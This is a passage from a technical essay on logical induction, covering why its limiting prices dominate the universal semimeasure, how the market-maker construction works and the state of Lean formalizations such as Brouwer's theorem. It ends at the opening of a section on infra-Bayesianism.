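A trader's trades up to day n have a total value in each world W in PC(Dₙ). The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day n and every such world, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor over the deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

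Buying a single share of φ at 0.40 does not exploit the market, because the trader can gain at most 0.60. Suppose the trader instead buys another share at 0.40 every day. If φ is never proved or disproved, the possible net value of the holdings after n days ranges from −0.40n to +0.60n. This range has no lower bound as n grows, so the trader does not exploit the market. If φ is proved on day 100, the lowest possible value is −39.60, on day 99, and from day 100 the holdings gain 0.60 a day without limit. The trader then exploits the market, so a logical inductor would have had to raise the price.

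The trader can also buy a share in a different theorem each day, and then the timing of the proofs matters. Suppose the nth theorem costs 0.40 on day n and is proved on day 3n. By day n, only a third of the purchases have paid off. If nothing proved so far connects the remaining theorems, some open world makes all of them false, and the holdings there are worth about n/3 − 0.40n, which falls without limit. The trader therefore does not exploit the market, even though every theorem it buys is underpriced. A trader that buys one share and waits for the proof before buying the next would succeed, because it never risks more than 0.40 and gains 0.60 each time. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this type to show that, for any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

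A trader can profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. After a proof of "φ or ψ", the shares pay at least $10 in every open world, even if φ and ψ both stay undecided forever.

Universal induction also limits betting profits. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on each bit at the odds implied by a mixture ξ, dividing the money according to the probabilities given by a component νᵢ with weight wᵢ. If ξ and νᵢ are both probability measures, the gambler has νᵢ(x)/ξ(x) dollars after the string x, which by domination is at most 1/wᵢ. If wᵢ is 1/1024, the gambler never has more than $1,024. The proof of inexploitability uses the same idea, but no lemma carries over. The gambler settles each bet before making the next, while a trader may hold shares that never pay out. The logical induction criterion also doesn't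 specify the most a trader can win.

### Logic and polynomial time in Lean

Most of the logic has already been formalized in Lean. The Formalized Formal Logic project has propositional formulas and valuations, with proofs of soundness and completeness. A valuation is a propositionally consistent world, and the valuations that satisfy Dₙ make up PC(Dₙ), so a logical induction project could reuse its definitions for both. Reservoir's *Foundation*, the index entry for the project's main library, lists four packages that depend on the library, three from the same project and one a collection of formal proofs about AI safety. Mathlib alone would provide less. When Walker (2025), in *incompleteness, undecidability*, asked for code for reasoning about formal systems, the answers pointed to Mathlib's definitions of a computable function and a complete theory.

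The logic library's classical propositional formulas treat an atom and its negation as two separate basic forms. Negating a longer formula moves the negation down to the atoms, so negating it twice gives back the original formula. In a market over these formulas, φ and "not not φ" would therefore be one sentence with one price. But Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a trading strategy that buys whichever of the two is cheaper and sells the other. The difference is probably harmless, since any logical inductor must make the two prices converge. Still, a formal version using these formulas would define a slightly different object from the paper's.

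The abstract formal systems in *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* are a less suitable candidate. They serve incompleteness theorems such as Chaitin's (a consistent system can prove K(x) > n only for n below some limit), whereas a deductive process only has to produce sentences with connectives, and it needs worlds to evaluate them. Someone could extend the interface, which would be import after generalizing, but there is little reason to when valuations are already available. In Isabelle, *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (Popescu and Traytel, 2026) sets a good precedent for the general method by proving the theorems for a partially specified logic and then applying the result to two concrete cases. Logical induction would suit this treatment because its existence theorem holds for every deductive process.

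Only the later parts of the paper, on expected values and a reasoner's beliefs about itself, need arithmetic. They require the theory to represent computable functions, which means that for each computable f there is a formula with which the theory can prove both the value of f(n) and that no other value fits. Formalized Formal Logic has a similar theorem, that for any set a program can list, there is a formula the theory proves of exactly the members. Applied to the pairs (n, f(n)), this theorem gives the correct values but not the proof that they are unique, so a project would need one more lemma. The library also has a formal sentence for a theory's consistency, which Palalansoukî (2024) used in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* to prove the second incompleteness theorem. A formal version of the theorem that an inductor learns to trust its own axioms could start from that sentence.

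Polynomial time is also reasonably well formalized. Mathlib's *Computable functions* defines it with Turing machines, for functions between any two types that have an encoding. One counted step may contain several elementary operations, but their number is bounded for a fixed machine, so a polynomial bound remains polynomial. That is enough to define an efficiently computable trader, but proving that a given trader is efficient takes more work because it requires constructing the machine. A complexity library listed on Reservoir would help, because it contains Cobham's theorem, which describes the polynomial-time functions without machines, as those built from a few basic functions by composition and a restricted form of recursion. Milovanov's resource-bounded machines can consult an oracle, which traders don't need. All of this is general library material that isn't specific to universal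 induction.

The format in which a trader writes its formulas turns out to matter as well. Several traders in the paper keep to a budget. If r is the money left, α the number of shares the trader would ideally buy and p the price, then after the purchase the trader has

r′ = r − min(α, r)·p.

The old amount r occurs twice on the right, so a formula written out in full doubles with every purchase. After thirty purchases it contains more than a billion copies of the starting budget, and no polynomial-time program could keep writing it out. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this with dynamic programming, which computes each intermediate result once and then refers back to it. If a Lean formalization defined expressible features as ordinary expression trees, traders in the paper's main proofs would no longer count as efficient.

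### What holds in the limit

The theorems about the universal semimeasure M concern limiting prices because the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, for instance by setting every price to 0 on day 23. The inductor they construct also prices all but finitely many sentences at 0 each day, while M gives every string a positive value, so its prices on any single day cannot dominate M.

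The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If the price kept falling below p − ε and rising above p + ε, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least 2ε each time. The limits are coherent, meaning that theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities.

To compare P∞ with M, take atoms b₁, b₂, … that the axioms never mention. For a string x, let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the sentence that b₁, b₂, … begin with the bits of x. P∞(011), for instance, is the limiting price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". By coherence P∞(x0) + P∞(x1) = P∞(x), so P∞ is a probability measure on bit sequences in the ordinary sense, with no semimeasure loss. For a consistent theory, the paper then proves two theorems:

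- Domination: there is a constant C > 0 such that P∞(x) ≥ C·M(x) for every string x.
- Strict domination: for every constant C > 0 there is a string x with P∞(x) > C·M(x).

Putnam's argument is not an obstacle, because P∞ is not computable. The theory does not need axioms. Without them, the b's are undecided bits, so a first formal version could omit first-order logic.

### Why the limiting prices dominate

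Both proofs depend on a lemma about pooling traders. Suppose there were traders T¹, T², …, produced by one efficient program, such that the worth of Tᵏ never falls below −$1 in any open world but gets up to $k in some open world. (Tᵏ makes no trades before day k.) The lemma states that no logical inductor allows this, because a pooled trader could exploit it. The pool follows trader number j·2ʲ at a scale of 2⁻ʲ, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Vⱼ be the worth of trader number j·2ʲ plus $1, so that Vⱼ is never negative. The scales add up to at most 1, so the pool's worth is at least

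(2⁻¹V₁ + 2⁻²V₂ + …) − 1 ≥ 2⁻ᵏVₖ − 1

for every k whose trader has started. This is the mixture lemma again, applied to a finite sum. Since Vₖ gets up to about k·2ᵏ, the pool's worth gets up to about k − 1, for every k, and it never falls below −1.

Now suppose that domination fails for every C. For each k, give a trader Tᵏ a budget of $1. M(x) is uncomputable, but a program can compute approximations A(x, n) in time polynomial in n and the length of x. These approximations never exceed M(x) and tend to M(x) as n grows. A polynomial-time trader can therefore use them in place of M, running the approximation for longer each day. They may be far too low for a very long time, but there is no limit on how long the trader can wait.

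On day n, Tᵏ goes through the first n strings and buys shares in "the sequence begins with x" if their price is below A(x, n)/(2(k + 1)). It buys a full share if the price is below half that threshold and the budget allows. For k = 3, it buys only when the price is below A(x, n)/8, and the threshold for a full share is A(x, n)/16.

The mean value of the holdings is their total value when each share in x is valued at M(x). Every dollar spent buys at least 2(k + 1) dollars of mean value, because the price was below A(x, n)/(2(k + 1)) and A(x, n) is at most M(x). Since domination fails, there is a string x with P∞(x) < M(x)/(8(k + 1)). From some day on, A(x, n) is at least M(x)/2, and the price is low enough for a full share every day. As long as Tᵏ has spent less than 50 cents, it can afford at least half a share, which adds at least M(x)/2 to the mean value. (The paper has M(x) here, a harmless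 error that Lean would reject.) Either this continues until the mean value reaches k + 1 dollars, or Tᵏ spends 50 cents, which buys at least that much mean value.

The proof still has to find a world in which the shares really pay that much. If M were a probability measure, the mean value would be the average payout, and no average exceeds the maximum. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to semimeasures by treating missing probability as the chance that the sequence stops. A formal proof can avoid infinite sequences altogether. Let q(x) be the number of shares held in x, and let B(x) be the best payout obtainable from x and its extensions. Working backwards from the longest string held, B(x) = q(x) + max(B(x0), B(x1)). By induction, the mean value of all shares in x and its extensions is at most M(x)·B(x), because

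q(x)M(x) + M(x0)B(x0) + M(x1)B(x1) ≤ M(x)·(q(x) + max(B(x0), B(x1))).

M is at most 1 for the empty string, so B is at least the mean value. Some string therefore pays at least k + 1, and the shares cost at most $1 in total. Since the b's do not appear in the axioms, a world in which they match this string always remains possible. In that world the value of Tᵏ reaches k, and the result follows from the pooling lemma.

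Nothing is ever proved about the bᵢ, so this profit exists only in some of the worlds that remain open. If exploitation required a profit in every open world, a market could price every bᵢ at 0 forever and domination would fail. The theorem therefore depends on a definition of exploitation that counts profits even if no proof ever confirms them.

The same technique gives a lower bound on the limiting probability of individual sentences. For some constant C > 0, every sentence φ that the theory cannot refute satisfies P∞(φ) ≥ C·2^(−K(φ)), where K is prefix Kolmogorov complexity. In the proof, the trader spends at most 2^(−K(φ)) dollars on each φ, so its total spending is at most $1 by the Kraft inequality.

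### Why the universal semimeasure does not dominate them

The proof of strict domination uses one more fact about P∞. Suppose that a program can list infinitely many sentences, all consistent with one another and with the axioms. Then there is an ε > 0 such that the limiting price of every sentence on the list is at least ε. To prove this, let Tᵏ buy up to k + 1 shares of listed sentences, each for less than 1/(k + 1). For k = 3, it buys up to four shares at under 25 cents each. The total cost is at most $1, and in a world where all the listed sentences are true, four shares pay $4. If the limiting prices came arbitrarily close to 0, every Tᵏ would complete its purchases, contradicting the pooling lemma.

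Number all programs, and let bᵢ stand for a guess at what program i outputs on input 0. Whenever program i is found to halt with output 1, add bᵢ to a list, and whenever it is found to halt with output 0, add "not bᵢ". The listed sentences are consistent with one another, and so are the conjunctions of the first n of them for n = 1, 2, 3, …. The limiting price of every conjunction is therefore at least some fixed ε. If Sₙ is the set of strings of length n that contain no wrong guess, then P∞ gives Sₙ a probability of at least ε for every n.

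No program can generate an infinite sequence of guesses without a wrong one, because another program could look up the guess about itself and output the opposite. It follows that M(Sₙ), the sum of M over the strings in Sₙ, tends to 0. These sums never increase with n, so they have a limit r. Suppose r > 0. Choose a length k with M(Sₖ) ≤ 6r/5 and a rational number q with 4r/5 ≤ q < r, and build the finite set Sₖ into a program. To guess the output of program n, for n > k, this program approximates M from below on the strings of length n that extend strings in Sₖ, until the total found reaches q. It then guesses the value of bit n that accounts for most of that total. (The paper also allows q = r, but then the search might never end.)

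If this guess is wrong, at least q/2 of the total, which is at least 2r/5, lies on strings whose last bit is wrong. That leaves at most 6r/5 − 2r/5 = 4r/5 for strings without a wrong guess, which contradicts M(Sₙ) ≥ r. So the program never guesses wrong, which is impossible, and r must be 0. Therefore P∞(Sₙ) stays above ε while M(Sₙ) tends to 0, and no constant C satisfies P∞(x) ≤ C·M(x) for every x.

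### What the two proofs could import

| What the proofs use | Where they use it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of M | The statements of both theorems | Direct import |
| Approximation of M from below | The trader's purchases; the program that guesses outputs | Direct import, plus a new polynomial-time version |
| M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x) | Best payout against mean value; the sums M(Sₙ) | Direct import |
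| Prefix complexity and the Kraft inequality | The bound for individual sentences | Direct import, once sentences have an encoding as strings |
| Mixture lemma | Pooling the traders | Shared general library |
| No program guesses every output | Strict domination | Shared general library |
| Valuations | Finding an open world with a high payout | Shared general library |
| Weights for a list of traders | The pooling lemma | Same proof idea |

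Milovanov's library should cover the direct imports. Neither proof uses the fact that M dominates the other lower semicomputable semimeasures. The same arguments show, for any lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, that P∞ dominates ν with a constant that depends on ν, and that ν does not dominate P∞. A project content with that version could skip the laborious proof that a program can list all such semimeasures. Without the library, the project would have to rewrite a few definitions, but the definition of a logical inductor would not change. Using M itself gives a single constant C that works for every ν when multiplied by the weight of ν in M. It also shows that no program can approximate P∞ from below, since M would then dominate P∞.

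Garrabrant and colleagues explain why letting bits stand for sentences and conditioning M on more axioms of PA each day does not produce a logical inductor. M gives probability zero to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of PA, for much the same reason that M(Sₙ) tends to 0. The probability of the first n axioms therefore tends to 0 as n grows, and conditional probabilities become ratios of two numbers that both tend to 0, which may behave badly. P∞ gives all the axioms together a positive probability, but it is the limit of prices that some other method has to produce.

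## How a logical inductor is built, and what the construction borrows

The theorems about limiting prices hold for anything that meets the logical induction criterion, so they would be empty if nothing met it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the criterion can be met by constructing an algorithm with three parts. The trading firm combines all efficiently computable traders into one large trader. The budgeter limits how much each individual trader can lose. The market maker sets each day's prices so that the large trader can gain almost nothing and therefore cannot exploit them, which implies that none of the individual traders can either.

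### The market maker

On day n, the market maker receives all earlier prices and a trading strategy T, whose formulas turn the day's prices into numbers of shares. It must find prices for that day at which T's trade is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world.

Suppose T combines two traders who both trade in a single sentence φ. At price p the first buys 0.9 − p shares and the second buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, they buy in total

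½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p,

which is zero at p = 0.7. At that price the first trader's weighted purchase is 0.1 shares and the second's weighted sale is also 0.1. Their trades cancel, so T gains nothing whether φ is true or false.

Some strategies never reach such a balance. One that buys a share at any price pushes the price up to $1, but a share that costs $1 cannot make a profit. Similarly, nobody can profit from selling at a price of zero. The market maker therefore looks for prices at which T buys only at $1 and sells only at $0. Garrabrant and colleagues describe these prices as the fixed points of an adjustment map. If T(p)[φ] is the number of shares of φ that T buys at prices p, the map is

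fix(p)(φ) = max(0, min(1, p(φ) + T(p)[φ])).

The map adds a number of shares to a price, which makes no economic sense, but only its fixed points matter. If the map leaves a price strictly between 0 and 1 unchanged, T is not trading in that sentence. An unchanged price must be 1 if T is buying and 0 if T is selling. In the example, fix(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p, whose only fixed point is 0.7.

If T trades in only one sentence, the intermediate value theorem guarantees a fixed point. If T trades in several, the price of one sentence can affect trades in another, so the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself has a fixed point. The possible prices form such a cube because T trades in finitely many sentences, and the map is continuous because traders may use only continuous formulas.

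A fixed point can be irrational, though, while prices must be rational, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't give its location. The market maker therefore searches through all lists of rational prices for the sentences in T and stops at the first that meets the 2⁻ⁿ limit. Checking a list is finite because only the truth values of the traded sentences matter, and k sentences have at most 2ᵏ combinations. The search must end because T's best possible profit varies continuously with the prices and is at most 0 at the fixed point, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ at all rational prices close enough to that point. Brouwer's theorem is used only to prove that the search ends. The search suits Lean well because Mathlib's partial functions allow open-ended searches, and a proof that a search always ends turns it into an ordinary computable function.

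The limit applies in every world, even those that break the rules of logic by making both φ and "not φ" true, so the market maker never uses the deductive process. If it sets prices against the same trader every day, the trader's total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in any world.

### The budgeter

The market maker can handle only one trader, so the traders have to be combined into one. A plain weighted sum does not work, because one trader's losses can outweigh another's gains. Suppose one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $4 a day. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, the sum loses 50 cents a day even though the first trader is making money.

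The budgeter takes a trader T and a budget of b dollars, where b is a positive whole number. Let V(W) be the worth of T's earlier trades in world W, and let L(W) be the loss that today's trade would cause there. The budgeter multiplies today's trade by the smallest value, over all worlds still open, of

1 / max(1, L(W)/(b + V(W))).

Here b + V(W) is the money T has left in W. If T has 4 cents left in some world and today's trade would lose 12 cents there, the factor is at most 1/3. The reduced trade loses at most b + V(W) in W, so the value of the holdings never falls below −b. If T's original trades would have brought the value to −b or lower in a world that was open at the time, the budgeter blocks all of T's later trades.

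The budgeter therefore scales a trader down on at most one day, because it blocks the trader permanently from the next day on. This can shut out a good trader. Suppose a trader tries to buy three shares at 40 cents each, shortly before a proof settles the sentence in its favor. With a budget of $1, it gets only 2.5 shares and never trades again. A copy with a budget of $2 gets all three shares and keeps trading.

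If T exploits a market, T's worth has a lower bound, so its losses are limited. A copy of T with a budget larger than that limit makes all the same trades, so it also exploits the market. The required budget isn't known in advance, so the firm includes a copy for every budget b.

The budgeter is the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process. To find which worlds the process leaves open, the budgeter tries every assignment of truth values to the atoms involved.

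### The trading firm and the contradiction

Garrabrant and colleagues enumerate the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial. On day n they run program k for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If it outputs a valid strategy in time, trader k follows that strategy, and otherwise trader k does nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. The time limit avoids the difficulty that led Levin to semimeasures, because if a program hangs, its trader just makes no trade that day. The construction therefore needs neither missing probability nor approximation from below.

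Let B(k, b) be trader k with a budget of b dollars, starting on day k. The firm's strategy is the sum

F = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · B(k, b).

The sum is infinite, but on any given day it reduces to a finite strategy. Only the first n traders are active on day n. For each one, a program can use the formulas to compute a number C greater than the most the trader could have lost by then. All copies with a budget above C trade identically, so a single copy of weight 2^(−k−C) can replace them.

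Each copy can lose at most its budget, so the most the whole firm can lose is

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · b = (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) · (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 · 2 = 2 dollars.

The algorithm now alternates between the firm and the market maker. Each day, the firm works out its strategy from the earlier prices, leaving the day's own prices as unknowns, and the market maker solves for them. Suppose trader k could exploit the resulting prices. Starting on day k instead of day 1 changes its worth by a bounded amount, so some copy B(k, b) would exploit them too. The other copies together lose at most $2, so in every open world

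worth of F ≥ 2^(−k−b) · (worth of B(k, b)) − 2.

If an efficiently computable trader exploited the prices, the right-hand side would have no upper bound. But the market maker keeps F's worth below $1, so no such trader exists, and the algorithm is a logical inductor.

Since F is worth less than $1, the same inequality implies that B(k, b) is always worth less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For k + b = 10, that is $3,072. This bound comes from the particular algorithm, since the logical induction criterion alone sets no such maximum.

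The proof doesn't require the traders to be efficient, only that a program can produce every listed trader's strategy for each day. A Lean project could therefore prove the theorem for any computable list of traders and handle polynomial time in a separate lemma. But the list cannot contain every computable trader if the theory can express facts about programs. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its price today is below 50 cents. A trader with enough time can run the market's program to compute that price, then buy one share if it is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It gains at least 50 cents each time, and if it waits for each proof before trading again, it exploits the market. This is Putnam's argument again, with a trader in place of the sequence that defeats a predictor.

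### The firm and the universal mixture

The firm resembles the universal mixture, since both assign a positive weight to everything on an infinite list. The inequality above is the mixture lemma, applied to the worth of each copy plus its budget. But the universal mixture makes the predictions itself, whereas the firm trades against the prices, which are the logical inductor's predictions. The lemma shows that the firm loses at most $2 while keeping a share of any trader's profit. Conclusions about the prices also require the market maker's limit on the firm's profit.

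In universal induction the lemma yields the ten-bit bound directly, because a component's score is the probability it gave to the data. Garrabrant and colleagues list this constant limit on error among the successes that a reasoner about logic should copy. The corresponding limit for their algorithm applies to profit, and it is harder to interpret. A maximum profit of $3,072 allows fewer than 5,120 purchases by the trader that waits for each proof before buying the next theorem at 40 cents. But while it waits for a long proof, any number of other theorems may be priced just as badly without counting toward the limit. For each property they want to prove, Garrabrant and colleagues have to find a trader that would profit if the property failed.

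A program also cannot calculate how long a theorem's price may stay low. Suppose a program could take any φ and ε and output a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price at or below 1 − ε after the day given for that ε, trying ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The second search would succeed exactly when φ is not a theorem, because the limiting price of a non-theorem is below 1. One of the two searches would therefore always succeed and decide provability, which no program can do for a theory such as PA. In universal induction, we also cannot say when a component's ten bits will be lost, but their total is fixed.

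The weights also behave differently as evidence comes in. Suppose a new sentence comes up for trading every day and is proved true by the next morning. A mixture that gives weight 2/3 to a predictor that always assigns probability 0.9, and weight 1/3 to one that always assigns 0.3, starts at 0.70. Bayes' rule then shifts weight to the first predictor, and the mixture's next three predictions are about 0.81, 0.87 and 0.89.

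Suppose the firm consists of the two traders from the earlier example. Counting all their copies, their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so the first price is again 0.70, and it stays there for eight days because the weights don't change. Before weighting, the second trader loses 12 cents a day, or 96 cents over the eight days, so on the ninth day its copy with a $1 budget has only 4 cents left. The exact fixed point that day is irrational, (89 − √201)/100, so the market maker has to use a nearby fraction such as 0.748. From the tenth day that copy is out of the market and the price is 0.78. Once the nineteenth day has begun and the $2 copy is also gone, the price is about 0.83. The price approaches 0.9 as larger budgets run out, but far more slowly than the mixture's predictions do.

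The slowness comes from these particular traders, who trade the same amounts however well they have done. A trader can also reinvest. Suppose it has m dollars, gives φ a probability of q, and buys

m(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

shares at price p. If φ is true it ends up with m·q/p dollars, and if φ is false with m(1 − q)/(1 − p). When all traders do this, their purchases add up to zero exactly when p is the average of their probabilities, weighted by money. With 50 cents behind 0.9 and 25 cents behind 0.3, that gives 0.70. If φ is true, the first trader then has 6/7 of the money, just as Bayes' rule gives the first predictor a weight of 6/7. A market of such traders is therefore a Bayesian mixture, as long as every share pays out before the next trade. (Near 0 and 1 the formula involves division by numbers close to zero, which traders can only approximate.) The list of traders includes approximate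 versions of these and many others, and in logical induction some shares never pay out.

| | Universal mixture | Trading firm and market maker |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the list | Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Traders, with a copy for each budget |
| A program that hangs | Probability goes missing | No trade that day |
| Why no term can ruin the sum | Probabilities are never negative | The budgeter limits losses |
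| How a prediction arises | Ratio of two values of the sum | Search near a fixed point |
| Error of approximation | No computable bound | At most 2⁻ⁿ dollars of profit on day n |
| What evidence changes | The weights | The money that traders have left |

Universal induction has no counterpart to the fixed point, the budget or the search for rational prices. Its components don't react to the mixture's predictions or go into debt, and nobody has to check an approximation against a known limit before using it.

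Conversely, the prices of any logical inductor can arise from a market that contains all the efficiently computable traders and one additional trader. The efficiently computable traders are given budgets and weights, and the additional trader takes the opposite side of their combined trades, so the market balances at the inductor's prices. Since those prices are inexploitable, each budgeted trader k can gain at most some finite amount Gₖ, and the additional trader's losses stay finite if the weights are small enough, for example 2⁻ᵏ/(1 + Gₖ). The firm's fixed weights might not be small enough, because Gₖ could grow faster than 2ᵏ, and the definition of a logical inductor gives no way to compute Gₖ.

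So far the new trader cancels the others at any price p, so every price would balance the market. To single out the inductor's price P(φ), the new trader also buys P(φ) − p shares of each sentence φ, which is zero only when p = P(φ). The market picture therefore applies to every logical inductor, but the extra trader needs the prices in advance, which limits how much the converse explains.

The existence proof does not depend on the universal-induction library. Most of what it uses is general material that the domination proofs also use, and running a program for a limited number of steps belongs to general computability theory. The one large theorem the construction has to import comes from topology.

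### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems in Lean

Brouwer's theorem has been available in proof assistants other than Lean for many years. Isabelle's *Brouwer Fixpoint* is Robert Himmelmann's translation of a proof that John Harrison wrote for HOL Light. Brendan Seamas Murphy proved the theorem in Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, using homology, a method that distinguishes shapes by their holes. In *Brouwer's theorem*, metakuntyyy (2024) wanted to move this proof to Lean 4 for work on game theory and found that it no longer compiled. Murphy explained that the project was already out of date with Mathlib when it was finished. Mathlib's treatment of homology had also been rebuilt since then, so two experienced contributors, Johan Commelin and Joël Riou, recommended rewriting the proof with the old code as a detailed plan. The mathematics had no mistake, but because nobody had kept the code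 up to date, a machine-checked theorem that could once be imported directly now counted only as "same proof idea".

A year later, *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem* (Lyu, 2025) announced a Lean 4 proof that avoids homology. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) gives the full account. The proof first handles the standard simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It places a grid of fractions with denominator l on the simplex and labels each grid point with a coordinate that the map does not decrease. A combinatorial theorem by Herbert Scarf then gives a small cluster of points with suitable labels. As l grows, the clusters shrink, and a subsequence of them converges to a fixed point.

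For a single price p, the simplex consists of the pairs (p, 1 − p), and the labels record whether the adjustment map raises or lowers the price. At least one pair of neighboring fractions must have opposite labels, because the map cannot lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1. In higher dimensions, Scarf's theorem takes the place of this argument, and its formal proof is 2,600 of the project's 4,768 lines.

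The market maker needs the theorem for a cube of prices, and Lyu and Li's version covers that case. They extend their result to finite products of simplices because each player's mixed strategy in game theory is a point in a simplex. The interval from 0 to 1 is the simplex with two coordinates, so the cube of prices for k sentences is a product of k such simplices. They prove the extension by embedding the product in one larger simplex and mapping that simplex continuously back onto the product. A logical induction project would have to translate each price into a pair of coordinates, prove that its adjustment map is continuous, and apply the theorem.

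The finite half of this proof is nearly enough for the market maker, since it produces approximate fixed points with rational coordinates. A project could perhaps use it without passing to the limit, but would then need a bound on how fast each strategy reacts to price changes, which the brute-force search does not require.

The published version of Lyu and Li's code is fixed to Lean 4.22.0, which is older than any version that the autumn 2026 releases of Milovanov's library use. The existence proof doesn't need Milovanov's library, but anyone who also wants the domination theorems would have to get both to run on the same Lean version. Lyu and Li are still developing a separate version of their code, so the gap may close.

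A proof of Brouwer's theorem in Mathlib itself would be more convenient, since Mathlib's maintainers update its proofs whenever the library changes. According to lean-eval's *Schauder fixed-point theorem*, in mid-2026 a proposed addition of Brouwer's theorem (pull request 36770) was under review, and Mathlib already contained part of the work on Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result that leads to the theorem. The lean-eval page describes a problem from a benchmark for AI systems that write Lean proofs. Four AI systems solved the problem, which generalizes Brouwer's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, between May 26 and June 1, 2026.

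AI systems had also solved the finite-dimensional problems by then. lean-eval's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* states the result for any nonempty, compact and convex set in d-dimensional space, which includes the cube. According to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, ByteDance's Seed Prover had solved it by the start of June, along with Kakutani's theorem and the existence of Nash equilibria. By late November the top system on lean-eval, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 problems, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which is far harder than Brouwer's theorem. Even without Lyu and Li's project, the lack of a proof of Brouwer's theorem would no longer seriously hinder formalizing logical induction.

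The benchmark requires only that a solution be correct, and lean-eval explicitly excludes readable and reusable code from its aims. This matters less than it might seem for a theorem like Brouwer's, because a project that cites the theorem depends on its statement and can ignore thousands of lines of ugly proof. The proof becomes a problem when an update to Lean or Mathlib breaks it, as happened to Murphy's project, though an AI system that can find the proof once can presumably find it again.

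Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to maps that assign a set of points to each point. lean-eval's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* requires each set to be nonempty, closed and convex, and allows the sets to enlarge suddenly only in the limit. Under these conditions, some point belongs to the set assigned to it. The suggested proof approximates the set-valued map by ordinary continuous maps, applies Brouwer's theorem to each, and takes a limit.

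The trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at any higher price switches abruptly from a trade of 1 to a trade of −1, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Kakutani's extension of the theorem does apply if the trader may make any trade between −1 and 1 at exactly 50 cents, and the market then balances at that price with a trade of zero. Logical induction excludes such traders, but reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, need Kakutani's theorem. *Bounded oracle induction* uses this connection to suggest that someone might have discovered logical induction by starting from reflective oracles.

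## A-measures, convex sets and the two dualities of infra-Bayesianism

The basic definitions of infra-Bayesianism use convex analysis and measure theory and, unlike those of logical induction, don't mention programs. They start from a space X of outcomes. Appel and Kosoy first required X to be a compact metric space, such as the space of infinite bit sequences. They later allowed any Polish space, a broader class that includes the whole numbers and the real line.

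### From distributions to a-measures

An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a finite non-negative measure on X, whose total mass need not be 1, and b is a non-negative number. The value it assigns to a function f is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f with respect to m. On two outcomes, the a-measure ((0.2, 0.5), 0.3) assigns f the value 0.2f₁ + 0.5f₂ + 0.3. A probability distribution is an a-measure with total mass 1 and b = 0. If f is a utility, b can represent the utility of outcomes that the agent has already ruled out.

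A set H of a-measures values f by its worst case:

E_H(f) = inf {m(f) + b : (m, b) in H}.

The original posts also use sa-measures, in which m may be negative in places as long as b is at least as large as the total negative mass. This condition guarantees a non-negative value for every f between 0 and 1. For example, the pair ((−0.3, 0), 0.3) values f at 0.3(1 − f₁). Adding it to ((0.5, 0.5), 0) gives ((0.2, 0.5), 0.3), an ordinary a-measure that values every such f at least as highly as before. Adding an ordinary a-measure could not have produced this change, because it cannot reduce the mass at outcome 1. Appel and Kosoy therefore need signed pairs to describe everything that can be added to a set without lowering any worst case.

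An infradistribution, in the original version, is a set of sa-measures that meets these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nonempty | H has a member | A worst case over nothing would be infinite |
| Closed | H contains its limit points | Limit points change no value, so H may as well include them |
| Convex | H contains all mixtures of its members | A mixture is never worse than the worst of its parts |
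| Upper-complete | A member plus any sa-measure is also a member | Such additions never lower a value |
| Positive minimal points | Members that do not arise by such additions are a-measures | Raising f never lowers its value |
| Continuous | E_H is uniformly continuous | Small changes in f have small effects |
| Normalized | E_H(0) = 0 and E_H(1) = 1 | This replaces the rule that probabilities add up to 1 |

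Closure, convexity and upper completeness make the representation unique. The set {p, q} and the set of all mixtures of p and q give every function the same worst-case value, but only the second can be part of an infradistribution. Two sets that meet all the conditions are equal exactly when they give every function the same worst-case value, which is convenient in Lean.

If a set meets every condition except normalization, subtracting E_H(0) from every constant and then dividing each pair by E_H(1) − E_H(0) usually normalizes it. The division fails only if E_H(0) = E_H(1), which means that the agent's choices make no difference in the worst case. Bayesian conditioning similarly fails on an event of probability 0.

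The later version assigns values to all bounded continuous functions, including negative ones. Extra mass lowers the value of a function equal to −1, so the only addition that lowers no function's value is a larger constant. Upper completion therefore adds only pairs with larger constants, and no longer adds signed pairs.

### What the constant does in an update

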